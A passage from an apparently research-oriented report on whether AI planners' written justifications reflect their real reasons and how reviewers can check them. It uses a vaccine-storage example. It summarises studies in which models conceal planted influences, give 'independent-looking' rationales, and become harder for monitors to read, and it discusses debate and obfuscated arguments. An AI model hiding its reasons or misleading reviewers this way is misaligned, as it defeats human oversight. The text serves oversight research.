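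Comparisons are more likely to be unfaithful. Suppose the planner stops at the first plan it finds that reaches the goal, and that plan is to move the vaccines. The pharmacist asks why it didn't choose repair, so the planner works out a repair plan, finds that it scores 9 points less, and adds this to the graph. The comparison is correct and helps justify the move, but it played no part in the choice. The planner would have chosen to move the vaccines even if repair had scored 9 points more. A planner that searches until it can prove its plan optimal doesn't have this problem, because a better repair plan would have replaced the move.

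Engineers can check this by editing the model so that repair scores higher and running the planner again. If the program is deterministic and the settings stay the same, any change in the plan must come from the edit.

### When the graph comes afterwards

When a language model chooses an action and then writes a graph to support it, the graph may not show why the model chose that action. The graph is faithful if its claims and weights match whatever led to the choice inside the model, but nobody can read that process directly.

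The same problem affects chains of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that many language models write before they answer. Researchers have tested these far more than graphs, so most of the evidence for graphs is indirect. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe three ways in which a chain of thought can be unfaithful:

- The model has already settled on an answer and writes plausible reasons for it. Researchers can detect this by planting an influence and checking whether the model mentions it.
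- The model needs the extra computation that comes with writing, but the words don't describe that computation. Changing or removing steps can reveal this.
- The choice of words carries hidden information. If the answers get worse after somebody rewords the text without changing its meaning, the exact wording mattered in a way that readers can't see.

No single test detects all three, so a planner that passes one may still fail another.

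### Deleting a stated reason

An argument graph predicts which action the planner would choose if one of the graph's claims were false. In the first vaccine graph, if the other hospital has no free space, "move" falls to 0.35 and "repair" wins with 0.60. The pharmacist can test this by telling the language model that the other hospital is full. If the model still recommends moving, the graph doesn't describe how the model chooses.

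Researchers have done similar tests on chains of thought. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), Lanham and colleagues did experiments in 2023 in which they cut models' reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it and paraphrased it. The answers depended on the reasoning much more in some tasks than in others. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) describes experiments in which models often reached the same conclusion after researchers had altered their reasoning.

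An unchanged answer doesn't prove that the stated reason was false. The model may have noticed the inserted mistake and corrected it, or it may have had two reasons that were each enough to produce the answer. The same paper reports Parcalabescu and Frank's objection that these tests measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other, not how it works inside.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, studied a model that checks code for security flaws. They found a pattern of internal activity associated with the model writing that it had identified a flaw. Suppressing this pattern changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, while suppressing random patterns changed it in 5 to 11. This is some evidence that the written step was connected to the verdict, but the difference narrowly missed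 the usual threshold for statistical significance.

### Planting a hint

In the best-known test, researchers add a hint to a question and check whether the model's chain of thought shows that it used the hint. Young describes an influential version by Chen and colleagues (2025), who put six kinds of hint into multiple-choice questions. When a hint had influenced the answer, the chain of thought showed this in 25% of cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Unfaithful chains of thought, which left out the hint's influence, tended to be longer than faithful ones, so a more detailed explanation isn't necessarily more honest. Chen and colleagues also found that when reinforcement learning taught models to exploit hints, their chains of thought showed this less than 2% of the time.

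Young repeated the design with 498 questions and 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each kind of hint. All the hints for a question pointed to the same wrong answer. One kind of hint was a claim that a Stanford professor favoured that answer, and another was a claim that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation. Young counted a hint as influential if the model switched to the hinted answer. This happened in 10,276 cases that he could analyse.

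He measured acknowledgement in two ways. In the first, a language model judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. In the second, he searched for telltale words such as "professor", and a panel of three models judged only the cases where the search found nothing.

| Hint | Single judge | Word search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
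| An answer key in the question's data | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The answer that the grading program expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer key obtained without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The two methods disagree most about the professor's opinion, perhaps because a model can mention an opinion without acknowledging that it relied on it. Results also depend on how researchers word the hints. By the single judge's count, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8% of influential hints, nearly twice the 39% in the earlier study. Young attributes the gap to his more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. A single percentage is therefore weak evidence of a model's general honesty, although even the best of the 12 models failed to acknowledge about one influential hint in ten, according to the single judge.

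Young also compared the models' reasoning with their final answers, using only a word search. On average, the reasoning mentioned the hint about 87.5% of the time, and the final answer only 28.6%. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young interprets the gap as suppression, though final answers are shorter and have less room for details. Either way, a graph that a model writes for a reviewer is more like a final answer than private reasoning, and could leave out just as much.

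Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes models that gave the same answer to logically contradictory questions and supported it with different reasoning each time. A pharmacist could run a similar test by asking whether moving is safer than repairing and then, in a new conversation, whether repairing is safer than moving. If the planner argues convincingly for "yes" both times, its arguments don't determine its answer.

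### Predicting the next choice

If an explanation gives a model's real reasons, it should help people predict what the model will do in similar cases. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, used this idea to test 18 models on 7,000 pairs of similar questions about health, business and ethics. For example, two patients might differ only in age. A second language model saw the first model's answer about one patient and had to predict its answer about the other, once with the explanation and once without. The score is the share of possible improvement that the explanation achieved:

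score = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

To take an invented example, if the predictor is right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the score is 0.09 / 0.30 = 30%. The models scored between 11% and 37%, so their explanations contained useful information. They were also more useful than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. This suggests that a model's explanations contain some information about its own reasons that outsiders lack.

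However, between 5% and 15% of explanations misled all five predictors that Mayne and colleagues used. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing the principle of not actively intervening when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. The principle is a reasonable argument for the first choice, but it can't have decided both, because swerving is an active intervention.

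Mayne and colleagues found that models seemed to struggle most to explain how they used the factors that mattered most to the task. When models predicted people's incomes, for instance, misleading explanations were more common if the two people being compared differed in education or occupation, but not if they differed in sex or race. Mayne and colleagues therefore don't think models are mainly hiding prejudice.

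These results are more encouraging than earlier ones. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) cites 2023 research in which people found explanations very convincing, but how convincing an explanation was did not correlate with how well it helped them predict the model's behavior.

### Can a monitor find the reasons?

Developers also use chains of thought to catch bad behaviour, usually by having a second model, called a monitor, read them. Monitorability is how well a monitor can detect a given behaviour or influence, and it differs from faithfulness. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) measures faithfulness with Mayne and colleagues' prediction test, but measures monitorability by testing whether a monitor that reads only the reasoning can detect that something changed the model's answer.

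Li and colleagues gave a jury of three language models the code, the reasoning, the final answer and the correct answer for each security analysis, and asked whether the analysis was correct, partly correct or incorrect. The jury's verdict matched the human label for 42% of one model's analyses, while always answering "correct" would have matched 53%. Across three models' analyses, the jury identified only 4 of the 34 incorrect ones. It had all the information it needed, so its failure isn't evidence that the reasoning was unfaithful.

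OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The company's *Safety overview* (2026) says the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, in tests where nobody had told the model to evade monitoring, most of the decline came from shorter chains of thought, which often left out the evidence the monitor needed. Some were empty or nearly empty. When OpenAI compared longer chains of similar length, much of the gap disappeared.

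Two sets of tests, one about health queries and one about destructive actions, were exceptions. In both, a planted influence shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning contained what OpenAI calls "an independent-looking rationale". This is worse for a reviewer than no rationale, because it looks like a complete explanation. On the health queries, though, Astra cited the influence in its final answers more often than Sol did. OpenAI also found that monitors still did much better with the chain of thought than with only the model's actions and final outputs, and it rates Astra as better aligned than Sol overall. Lower monitorability therefore shows that Astra's behaviour is harder to check by reading its reasoning, but not that Astra behaves worse.

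Davies and Bearman report that Google DeepMind also considers its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, harder to monitor than earlier ones, although its reasoning is still legible. Anthropic consistently finds some unfaithful reasoning in its tests, but less in its more powerful models. None of the three companies publishes results for a full set of faithfulness tests, and their methods differ too much for a direct comparison.

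### Does the motive matter?

Some people would say that an action can be justified whatever the planner's real reasons were. Whether an argument is sound doesn't depend on who wrote it or why. If the other hospital has room, the boxes stay cold and no alternative is better, then moving the vaccines is right, even if the planner chose it by tossing a coin. Similarly, a proof checker accepts a valid certificate even from a planner full of bugs. Christiano defines a good action by how a person would judge it after a detailed explanation, and that explanation doesn't have to give the system's real reasons either.

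This position is convincing when the reviewer can check everything that matters, which the pharmacist usually can't. She may phone the other hospital to confirm that it has room, but she has to take many other claims on trust. The planner's motive matters for those claims because a planner that aims only for approval has an incentive to put false ones where she is least likely to look, whereas an honest planner's mistakes could be anywhere.

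The planner's motive also affects what she can learn from an omission. Suppose, to use invented figures, she thinks there is a 30% chance that the planner has found a serious objection to moving. If it reports 90% of the serious objections it finds, and it reports none here, the chance falls to about 4%. If it is building a case for a choice it has already made and reports only 10% of them, the same omission lowers the chance only to about 28%. When the planner is acting as an advocate, the same graph with the same true claims can therefore be much weaker evidence that it found no serious objection.

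Defenders of the first view can answer that a second system should argue for repair and point out what the planner left out. This works if the second system can find the same information. If only the planner has access to the records of the courier's late deliveries, the second system can't cite them.

Knowing the real reasons also helps predict what the planner will do next. Suppose it recommended moving because the text it read included an advertisement for a courier company, and then it wrote a graph about free space and insulated boxes. Moving might still be the right decision today. But from the graph, the pharmacist would expect the planner to recommend repair whenever the other hospital is full, and she could be badly wrong.

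For routine decisions, she could reasonably judge the planner by its record instead of its explanations. But a record of ordinary refrigerator failures is weak evidence of how the planner would handle a citywide power cut. A faithful explanation could show her in advance that the planner never considers whether the other hospital has electricity.

### Which uses need the real reasons

Whether the pharmacist needs a faithful graph depends on what she wants to do with it.

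| Use | Does it need the real reasons? |
|---|---|
| Approve one action after checking every important claim and alternative | No |
| Collect arguments and alternatives for her own decision | No |
| Treat the planner's silence as evidence that it found no serious objection | Yes |
| Let the planner act without approval in similar cases | Yes, unless its record already covers such cases |
| Find out why a past decision went wrong | Yes |
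| Correct the planner by editing the graph | Yes |

A planner can accurately report a bad reason, so faithfulness alone isn't enough for any of these uses. For the uses that do need faithfulness, the pharmacist also has to know which part of the process the graph describes. An ArgEval graph faithfully shows how the arguments and base scores led to a recommendation, but it can't show why the language model chose those arguments and scores.

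Even this limited faithfulness helps people correct a system. Dejl and colleagues looked at one patient whose treatments ArgEval had ranked badly, then adjusted some base scores and clarified the descriptions of two facts about surgery. Across all 3,240 patient-treatment pairs, the share of scores that matched their labels rose from 80% to 88%. They chose a version of ArgEval with room for improvement, so the gain may not be typical. The edits could improve the scores only because ArgEval calculates its recommendations from the graphs. If a language model had chosen the treatments first and written the graphs afterwards, the same edits would have changed the explanations but not its next choice.

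## How can reviewers check the justification?

A faithful graph can still recommend the wrong action, so a reviewer has to check the graph's content as well as its origin. In the vaccine example, it could go wrong in five ways:

- False premise: the planner lists free space at the other hospital, but the refrigerator there filled up this morning.
- Bad inference: the planner concludes that the other hospital has room because it has a refrigerator.
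- Wrong weight: the free space has a base score of 0.8, when it deserves 0.5.
- Missing argument: nobody mentions the ice boxes.
- Missing alternative: nobody lists the half-empty refrigerator in the hospital's own laboratory.

No single check catches all five. The fastest ones run in less than a second, but they mainly confirm that the planner followed its own rules.

### What a program can check

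The simplest check is to validate the plan. A validator starts from the initial state and goes through the actions in order, checking that the current state meets each action's requirements before updating the state. Finally, it checks that the goals are met. In the blocks-world problem, where A is on B and B is on C, it would reject a plan that began by taking B off C, because A is in the way. It would also reject a plan in which the van leaves before anyone packs the vaccines. Validation catches bad inferences about what actions require and cause. It doesn't catch a false premise, such as that a closed road is open, because the validator uses the same model as the planner. It also doesn't compare the plan with alternatives, which requires an optimality certificate.

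A program can also recompute the strengths if the planner has stored its arguments, base scores and scoring rule. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (Akhtar and Freeman, 2026) describes a system in which language-model agents argue about how to label data from heating and ventilation equipment. A human reviewer can accept, reject, change or add arguments before a label enters the catalogue. Because the system keeps all the arguments and scores, an auditor can later recalculate the result without running a language model. This catches arithmetic errors and results that someone altered afterwards.

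Reviewers should work with the raw scores. In one of Akhtar and Freeman's examples, two labels have scores of 0.045 and 0.044, but the program rescales them and displays 1.00 and 0.99. A reviewer could mistake a near tie between two weak cases for one between two strong cases.

The program can then calculate how much each base score would have to change to alter the ranking. The table shows these amounts for the first vaccine graph, in which "move" scores 0.75 and "repair" 0.60, using the invented scores from earlier.

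| Claim | Base score | Score at which the two actions tie |
|---|---|---|
| The other hospital has room | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| The vaccines may warm on the road | 0.60 | None |
| Insulated boxes keep them cold | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| The vaccines avoid a journey | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| The spare part may be missing | 0.40 | 0.10 |

The smallest change to a single weight that produces a tie is 0.30, so the recommendation looks fairly safe from one wrong weight. It is less safe from several small errors, because the two actions tie if all five scores are wrong by just over 0.07, each in the direction that favours repair. Raising the neutral starting score for "repair" from 0.50 to 0.69 would also produce a tie, so the pharmacist should check that every option starts from the same score.

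Once somebody adds the ice boxes, "repair" leads by only 0.76 to 0.75, and a change of 0.02 in the score for the free space or the spare part produces a tie. The earlier figure of 0.30 looked comfortable because it measured only how much the ranking depends on the weights of claims in the graph, which didn't include the ice boxes.

### Asking questions and correcting the graph

To find false premises and missing arguments, somebody has to compare the graph with what they know. Critical questions, which each test one premise, tell the reviewer where to look. The three that ArgEval uses for medical treatments are easy to adapt to the vaccines:

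1. Is there any reason why this stock can't travel?
2. Does the evidence show that moving it does more good than harm?
3. Is there an incompatible action that would do better?

The third question can uncover a missing alternative, but a reviewer might answer it by comparing the move with repair as the planner described it. It would help to ask a fourth question, which is whether the main objections to repair could be overcome.

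The answers must then change the graph. Akhtar and Freeman illustrate this with an invented warranty claim for an air-conditioning unit, where the cause is either a drifting sensor or a loose linkage. Sensor drift initially scores 0.907 and the linkage 0.839. One argument for sensor drift cites a service bulletin about the problem, but the bulletin covers serial numbers 1000 to 1999 and the unit's number is 2407. The reviewer rejects this argument and adds one against sensor drift, that replacing the sensor didn't cure the fault. The score for sensor drift falls to −1.016, while the linkage stays at 0.839. Under the same rule, rejecting the bulletin argument alone would have put the linkage ahead, since that lowers sensor drift to about −0.04.

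Recomputing the strengths would not have revealed this error, because the arithmetic was right. Someone had to open the bulletin and read the serial numbers. Akhtar and Freeman chose the scores to illustrate the procedure, and they haven't measured whether using the procedure improves decisions. They also point out that their graph may still count one piece of evidence twice, because two of the arguments for sensor drift come from the same claim record.

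Corrections in ArgEval carry over to later cases. Users can edit the list of options, the arguments and their base scores, the facts that the language model extracts from a case, and the descriptions of the facts it should look for. Dejl and colleagues made the corrections mentioned earlier after looking at the case of one elderly patient. ArgEval had correctly recommended a short course of radiotherapy, but it ranked two unsuitable options, a longer course and surgery, above the drug temozolomide, which was suitable.

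The two errors had different causes. The graph for the longer course contained two correct objections, both that the shorter course usually suits elderly patients better, but four supporting arguments outweighed them, mainly because the patient was otherwise fit. Dejl and colleagues slightly raised the scores of the objections and lowered those of the supporting arguments until the longer course fell just below 0.5. For surgery, the language model had missed some facts. It extracted them once their descriptions were clearer, so the arguments' scores didn't need to change.

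Matching scores rose from 80% to 88% as a result, a net gain of about 251 patient-treatment pairs. ArgEval also ordered the treatments better, scoring 0.9775, up from 0.9654, on a measure where 1 is perfect. The corrected version did better than every other method that used the same language model, but it beat the plain model by only about three pairs.

A gain of 251 from one patient is less surprising given that the 360 synthetic patients are combinations of a few values. A third of them have a tumour in the same place, and half are 75 or 85 years old. A correction would probably help fewer patients in a real clinic. Dejl and colleagues also made the edits themselves and knew the correct labels, so the study doesn't show whether doctors would find the same errors.

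Weakening the arguments for the longer course could also harm younger patients, for whom it is often right. The higher total means the edits did more good than harm on this test, but some patients may still have received worse recommendations. Anyone who corrects a shared graph should therefore rerun the earlier cases and check every result that changes.

Adjusting base scores until the right option wins is also dangerous, because the same method can make the wrong option win. A reviewer should have a reason for each change other than the result it produces. Akhtar and Freeman propose a permanent record of who made each edit and why. Their prototype doesn't fully provide one, because a second edit to an argument overwrites the first.

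### Reviewing one piece at a time

A reviewer who reads a large graph from beginning to end may accept weak steps because she already agrees with the conclusion. Tor Økland Barstad's LessWrong post *Alignment with argument networks and assessment predictions* proposes splitting arguments into pieces that people can judge separately. Barstad designed the method for future systems that could outwit their reviewers, but the pharmacist could use parts of it today.

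Each node in Barstad's network contains either an assumption or an inference. Reviewers decide whether an assumption is true, but for an inference they decide only whether the conclusion follows, even if they reject the assumptions behind it. For example, "the other hospital has an empty refrigerator" is an assumption, and "an empty refrigerator there could hold all our stock" is an inference that fails if the refrigerator is small. The original graph combined them in the claim that the other hospital has room. Barstad would prefer reviewers not to know what the whole argument is about, so that their opinion of its final conclusion can't affect their verdict on a step.

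Reviewers also report how confident they are. Barstad would pay special attention to reviewers who are hard to fool, meaning they seldom accept arguments for contradictory conclusions. If fewer than 0.1% of those reviewers reject a typical step but 1% reject a particular one, that step deserves another look.

Sound pieces can still form a bad argument if the planner joins them wrongly. Barstad therefore adds questions about how the network fits together, such as whether a step relies on an assumption that the planner hasn't listed, or whether an important word is ambiguous. For example, "room" might mean floor space in one node and refrigerated shelves in the next.

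Even after careful review, each step in an argument may have a small chance of being wrong, so a longer argument is more likely to contain an error. If 20 independent steps are each 99% reliable, the chance that all are correct is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. With 100 steps, it is about 37%. For a reviewer to be 99% sure of a 20-step chain, each step would have to be about 99.95% reliable, which is hard to achieve outside mathematics.

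The conclusion may still be true if a step is wrong, because other arguments may support it. If two independent 20-step chains lead to the same conclusion, there is about a 97% chance that at least one is entirely correct. Barstad suggests using simulation to estimate how errors affect the conclusion. A program gives each node a probability of being wrong, makes nodes fail at random, and checks whether the remaining ones still establish the conclusion. It repeats this thousands of times, and the share of runs in which the conclusion is still established shows how well the argument withstands errors.

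Suppose moving the vaccines safely requires room at the other hospital (95% likely), an open road (95%) and insulated boxes that work (90%), where all the probabilities are invented. If these are independent, all three hold in about 81% of simulations. Adding a refrigerated van that works 80% of the time, and could protect the stock if the boxes failed, would raise the success rate to about 88%. But if hot weather could make both the boxes and the van fail, adding the van would raise it by less. The simulation therefore has to make nodes fail together when they share a weakness.

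Reviewing every node of a large network would take too much human time, so Barstad wants AI systems to predict what reviewers would answer. People can test these systems by reviewing a sample of nodes and comparing their answers with the predictions. He also suggests relying on a prediction only when several systems, built in different ways, agree. But a system that accurately predicts a reviewer's answers also reproduces her mistakes. A planner that can query such a system many times could also use it to search for false steps that people would probably accept.

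### Can the planner argue for the opposite?

Barstad's best-known test checks whether a scoring method distinguishes good conclusions from bad ones. An AI system builds the highest-scoring case it can for a claim, then for the opposite claim under the same rules. If both cases score highly, the rules leave what Barstad calls "wiggle room", and a high score is weak evidence for a claim.

Suppose the only rules for the vaccine graphs are that every claim must be true and that DF-QuAD calculates the strengths. The planner can make the best case for moving by submitting the first graph, in which "move" wins by 0.75 to 0.60, or the best case for repair by adding the ice boxes, which makes "repair" win by 0.76 to 0.75. All the claims in both graphs are true, so the planner can choose the winner by deciding what to leave out.

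The pharmacist could respond by requiring the final graph to include the arguments from both versions. "Repair" then wins until the planner splits the free space at the other hospital into two claims, which raises "move" to 0.83. She could then forbid separate scores for claims that rest on the same fact and run the test again. Each round can expose another weakness in the rules. Comparing the two graphs is also useful in itself, because it brought up the ice boxes.

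*What if Debate and Factored Cognition had a (mutated) baby?*, an unfinished draft that Barstad has abandoned, suggests counting how many steps a system needs to reach a contradiction, so the test need not be pass or fail. If a new rule raises that number, the rule has probably made people harder to fool.

But a bad scoring method can also pass the test. Barstad acknowledges in *Tor Okland Barstad's Shortform* that any method that reliably picks out good judgments has little wiggle room, but a method can have little wiggle room for other reasons. For example, a rule that gave full marks to every argument for moving and none to any argument for repair would pass perfectly. Barstad would therefore restrict scoring methods to questions that don't favour a particular conclusion, and require their code to be short, which leaves less space to hide special exceptions. He would then check whether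 different methods within these limits support the same conclusions.

A more immediate problem is that the system has to argue equally hard for both sides. A planner that favours moving could write a weak case for repair, which would make the rules seem stricter than they are. Barstad asks how to ensure equal effort but doesn't answer the question. He also thinks that rules strict enough to stop a system from arguing convincingly for both sides may work only in fields with precise terms, such as mathematics and programming.

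### A second system that argues back

In adversarial review, a second system tries to defeat the recommendation, so the planner does not have to argue against itself. The second system receives the graph and the same records as the planner. It can challenge any premise, inference or weight, and add arguments and alternatives. Developers can limit its reward to defects that the pharmacist confirms, so that it is not rewarded for eloquence.

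A report of no defects is informative only if the system usually finds the defects that exist. The hospital can measure this by deleting an important argument from each of ten old graphs and counting how many the system restores. If it restores four, the pharmacist shouldn't be very reassured when it finds nothing wrong with today's graph. Even a high count might overstate the system's ability to find real omissions, since the arguments people think to delete may be easier to find than those everybody overlooked.

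In the debate proposed by Irving, Christiano and Amodei, the planner can reply to an opponent. The two systems take turns, and each wins only if the other loses. A debate can follow one path through an argument, whereas Barstad's network covers the whole argument. If one step out of 20 is false, the opponent points to that step, the two systems argue about it in more detail, and the judge may not need to examine the other 19. Irving and colleagues also want the judge's opinion to settle by the end, which researchers can measure by asking the judge for an opinion after different statements.

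This fails when the opponent can't find the false step. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described this in 2020 as the obfuscated arguments problem. Suppose the planner divides the journey into 200 short stretches, calculates the temperature in the van for each, and concludes that the vaccines will stay cold. Similar journeys have spoiled vaccines, so the opponent is confident that one of the calculations is wrong, but it can't tell which. If it picks one at random, it has a 1 in 200 chance of being right. The judge will probably find nothing wrong with that calculation and side with the planner.

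If the judge instead accepts the objection that there must be a mistake somewhere, a dishonest opponent could use it against any long argument, including a correct one. Questioning the planner more closely might not help, because it may also be unable to find the mistake.

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a solution in 2025, called prover-estimator debate. It works roughly as follows:

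1. The prover divides its claim into smaller claims.
2. The estimator gives each smaller claim a probability of being true.
3. The prover argues that an estimate is too high or too low.
4. The two systems repeat the process on a disputed claim until they reach a question that the judge can answer.

The estimator no longer has to locate the mistake to express doubt about the conclusion. In the van example, it could give each of the 200 calculations a 99% probability of being correct. If they are independent, the chance that all are correct is about 13%. A prover that doesn't know where the mistake is will struggle to show that any of these estimates is far wrong.

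The same estimates would also defeat an honest prover whose 200 calculations were all correct. The mathematical guarantee therefore assumes stability, which means that for a true claim, the prover can find an argument whose conclusion hardly changes when the probabilities of its steps change slightly. A chain of 200 steps that all have to be nearly certain isn't stable, but an argument from the records of 50 similar journeys might be, because one wrong record would make little difference.

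The guarantee also assumes that the judge answers the smallest questions correctly and that the estimator has computing power comparable to the prover's. It applies to systems that play the game well, and training may not produce such systems. Nobody knows how many practical decisions have stable arguments. A hospital could still apply the idea informally by asking the planner for a shorter argument whenever its case depends on a long chain of nearly certain claims.

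### Trying the alternatives

All these checks rely on what people or AI systems believe about the actions. A more demanding check is to carry out the alternatives, usually in a simulation, and compare the results. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) uses this approach to test whether language models can diagnose the failures of other AI agents.

The simulated office belongs to an online shop, where small language-model agents issue refunds, cancel orders and correct stock records. After an agent fails a task, another model reads the full record of the attempt, chooses one step and proposes a different action for it. The program restores the office to its exact state before that step and carries out the new action. The original agent then finishes the task by itself in five separate runs.

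The agent might have succeeded on another attempt anyway, so the program also restarts five times from the same step with the agent's original action. Canale and Soulis call this the placebo. The diagnosis's score is the difference between the two success rates, in percentage points. When the program restarted tasks at random steps and changed nothing, 27.7% of the attempts succeeded, so a test without the placebo would have credited models for successes that were due to chance.

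Across 62 failures, the 13 models' average scores ranged from 32.3 to 51.3 points. None of the 78 pairwise differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the averages are too imprecise to rank the models. Individual diagnoses varied much more. In one task, nine models raised the success rate from one in five attempts to four or five in five, while another model chose a different step and lowered the rate from three in five to zero.

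Canale and Soulis also ranked the models by their agreement with the other models about where the task went wrong. GPT-6 Astra came first in that ranking but eighth in the actual test, which measured whether the correction worked. Agreement among reviewers is therefore a weak substitute for trying the action.

In a second experiment, models supervised agents during the task. Before each irreversible action, the supervisor could let it proceed or replace it, but it could intervene only once and didn't know whether the agent would fail. To test for false alarms, Canale and Soulis mixed the 62 failures with 25 tasks in which the agent had succeeded. Four models took part in both experiments, with these scores on the 62 failures:

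| Model | Diagnosis after the failure | Supervision during the task |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 47.1 | 45.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 45.2 | 30.6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 37.1 | 32.9 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 32.3 | 35.5 |

Only GPT-6.1 Sol's scores differed significantly. It tended to intervene early, and in 81% of cases it made the agent read something instead of correcting the action, so the agent could repeat its mistake later. Like the supervisor, a pharmacist reviewing a recommendation doesn't yet know how things will turn out. A hospital that wants a model to help her should test it on decisions with unknown outcomes as well as on its explanations of past failures.

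These results come from one simulated office, and a single agent produced 41 of the 62 failures. ReplayRCA also tests repairs to failed tasks rather than justifications for a choice. Still, its design would suit a planner. A program could restore the state in which the planner chose to move the vaccines, make the planner repair the refrigerator instead, and compare the outcomes with those from repeated runs of the move.

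ReplayRCA allows only one replacement action, but the best version of repair requires both calling the technician and packing the ice boxes. The planner should therefore replan the whole alternative before the simulation starts. Five runs are also too few to settle a single decision. If moving succeeds 75% of the time and repair 65%, a reliable comparison by the usual statistical standards needs more than 300 runs of each.

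A simulation can reveal wrong weights and false predictions, but only for the objects and events that its designers included. A small test in the real world doesn't have that limitation. For example, the pharmacist could put a thermometer in a packed ice box for an hour, or send one with an ordinary delivery to the other hospital. She can't replay the real decision, because spoiled vaccines can't be restored.

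### Which check finds the ice boxes?

Suppose the pharmacist receives the first graph, without the ice boxes, and has time for every check.

| Check | Result | Does it find the ice boxes? |
|---|---|---|
| Validate the plan | The move is possible | No |
| Recompute the strengths | 0.75 and 0.60 are correct | No |
| Find the smallest reversing change | One score would have to change by 0.30 | No |
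| Ask what could answer the objections to repair | Something could keep the stock cold until the technician finishes | Yes, if the person asked knows the pharmacy |
| Review each claim and inference separately | All are sound | No |
| Ask for the best case for repair, from the planner or a second system | Repair wins | Yes, if the system knows about them |
| Simulate both actions | Moving does better than plain repair | No, unless the simulator includes them |

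The easiest check that works is to ask the pharmacist, who can answer in a minute because the ice boxes are in her own storeroom. More elaborate checks could all miss the boxes if the hospital's records don't mention them, and more computing power wouldn't help. The planner should therefore ask people who know the place before it starts a long debate or simulation.

Adding the ice boxes creates a new graph, so the quick checks have to start again. The validator confirms that the staff can get enough ice and pack the boxes before the stock warms up. "Repair" now has only a narrow lead, and the pharmacist would do better to settle one of the claims by phoning the technician than to argue about the exact scores. If the spare part is in the van, the objection is dropped and the score for "repair" rises to 0.96. If it isn't, the objection gets a score of 1, "repair" falls to 0.46, and she should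 move the vaccines.

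## How well do people judge such justifications?

A justification that can be checked is useful only if reviewers judge it correctly. Researchers can test this by giving people a mix of sound and unsound recommendations. They record how often people accept the sound ones and reject the unsound ones, how long they take, and whether they are more confident when they are right. Asking people whether an explanation satisfied them is no substitute, because a persuasive case for a bad action may also satisfy them.

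Overall accuracy isn't enough either. Suppose, with invented figures, that half of a planner's recommendations are sound. One pharmacist accepts 90% of the sound ones and 50% of the unsound ones, while a colleague accepts 50% and 10%. Both are right 70% of the time, but the first lets half of the bad actions through and the second turns away half of the good ones. Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, separates these differences. If *H* is the share of sound recommendations that a reviewer accepts and *F* is the share of unsound ones, then:

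- Sensitivity: *d*′ = Z(*H*) − Z(*F*)
- Criterion: *c* = −½ × [Z(*H*) + Z(*F*)]

Z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations, so 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes 1.28. Sensitivity measures how well a reviewer tells sound justifications from unsound ones. The criterion measures how much evidence the reviewer requires before accepting a justification, and is higher for stricter reviewers. Both pharmacists have a sensitivity of 1.28, but their criteria are −0.64 and 0.64. A new way of presenting justifications could make reviewers more lenient without making them better at telling sound justifications from unsound ones.

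### Does a contrastive answer help?

*Contrastive Explanations of BDI Agents* (Winikoff, 2026) tested explanations from agents built on belief, desire and intention (BDI), a standard design for agents that act on goals and plans. The software searches the agent's tree of goals and plans for the reasons behind an action. If the user asks why the agent took one action rather than another, the software leaves out reasons that don't bear on the contrast.

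In one example, an agent picks up its own staff card on its way to get coffee from a kitchen. The full explanation has six reasons, including that a colleague with better coffee is out of her office. The contrastive answer, which explains why the agent didn't borrow somebody else's card, has only two reasons: it had its own card, and it prefers to use that one. In 1,000 randomly generated trees, the typical contrastive answer stayed about the same length as full explanations grew beyond ten reasons.

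Winikoff then recruited 161 people online and analysed 104 responses, after removing people who failed attention checks or gave inconsistent answers about trust. Participants read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, each in three situations. One group received full explanations, another contrastive ones and a third none. For both systems, median trust on a five-point scale was half a point higher with contrastive explanations than with full ones. Trust among people without explanations fell in between and didn't differ significantly from that of either other group. In two of the six situations, people without explanations were more likely than those with full explanations to believe that the system had acted correctly.

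Participants preferred the contrastive explanation in two situations and the full one in two others. In one of the situations where they preferred the full explanation, the contrastive one explained why the robot had turned a pancake with a spatula instead of tossing it, but left out that the pancake was ready to turn, which may have been what people wanted to know. Winikoff therefore suggests letting users name the alternative themselves.

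Winikoff counts higher trust as a success because the systems in the study were trustworthy. Participants had no bad choices to catch, so the same short answers might also raise trust in a planner that chooses badly. Sukkerd and colleagues' test of trade-off explanations was more demanding, but its participants didn't have to find an alternative the planner had missed.

### Catching an agent's mistakes

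*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies in which people tried to find errors in the work of a computer-use agent, a language model that operates a web browser and other software. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm.

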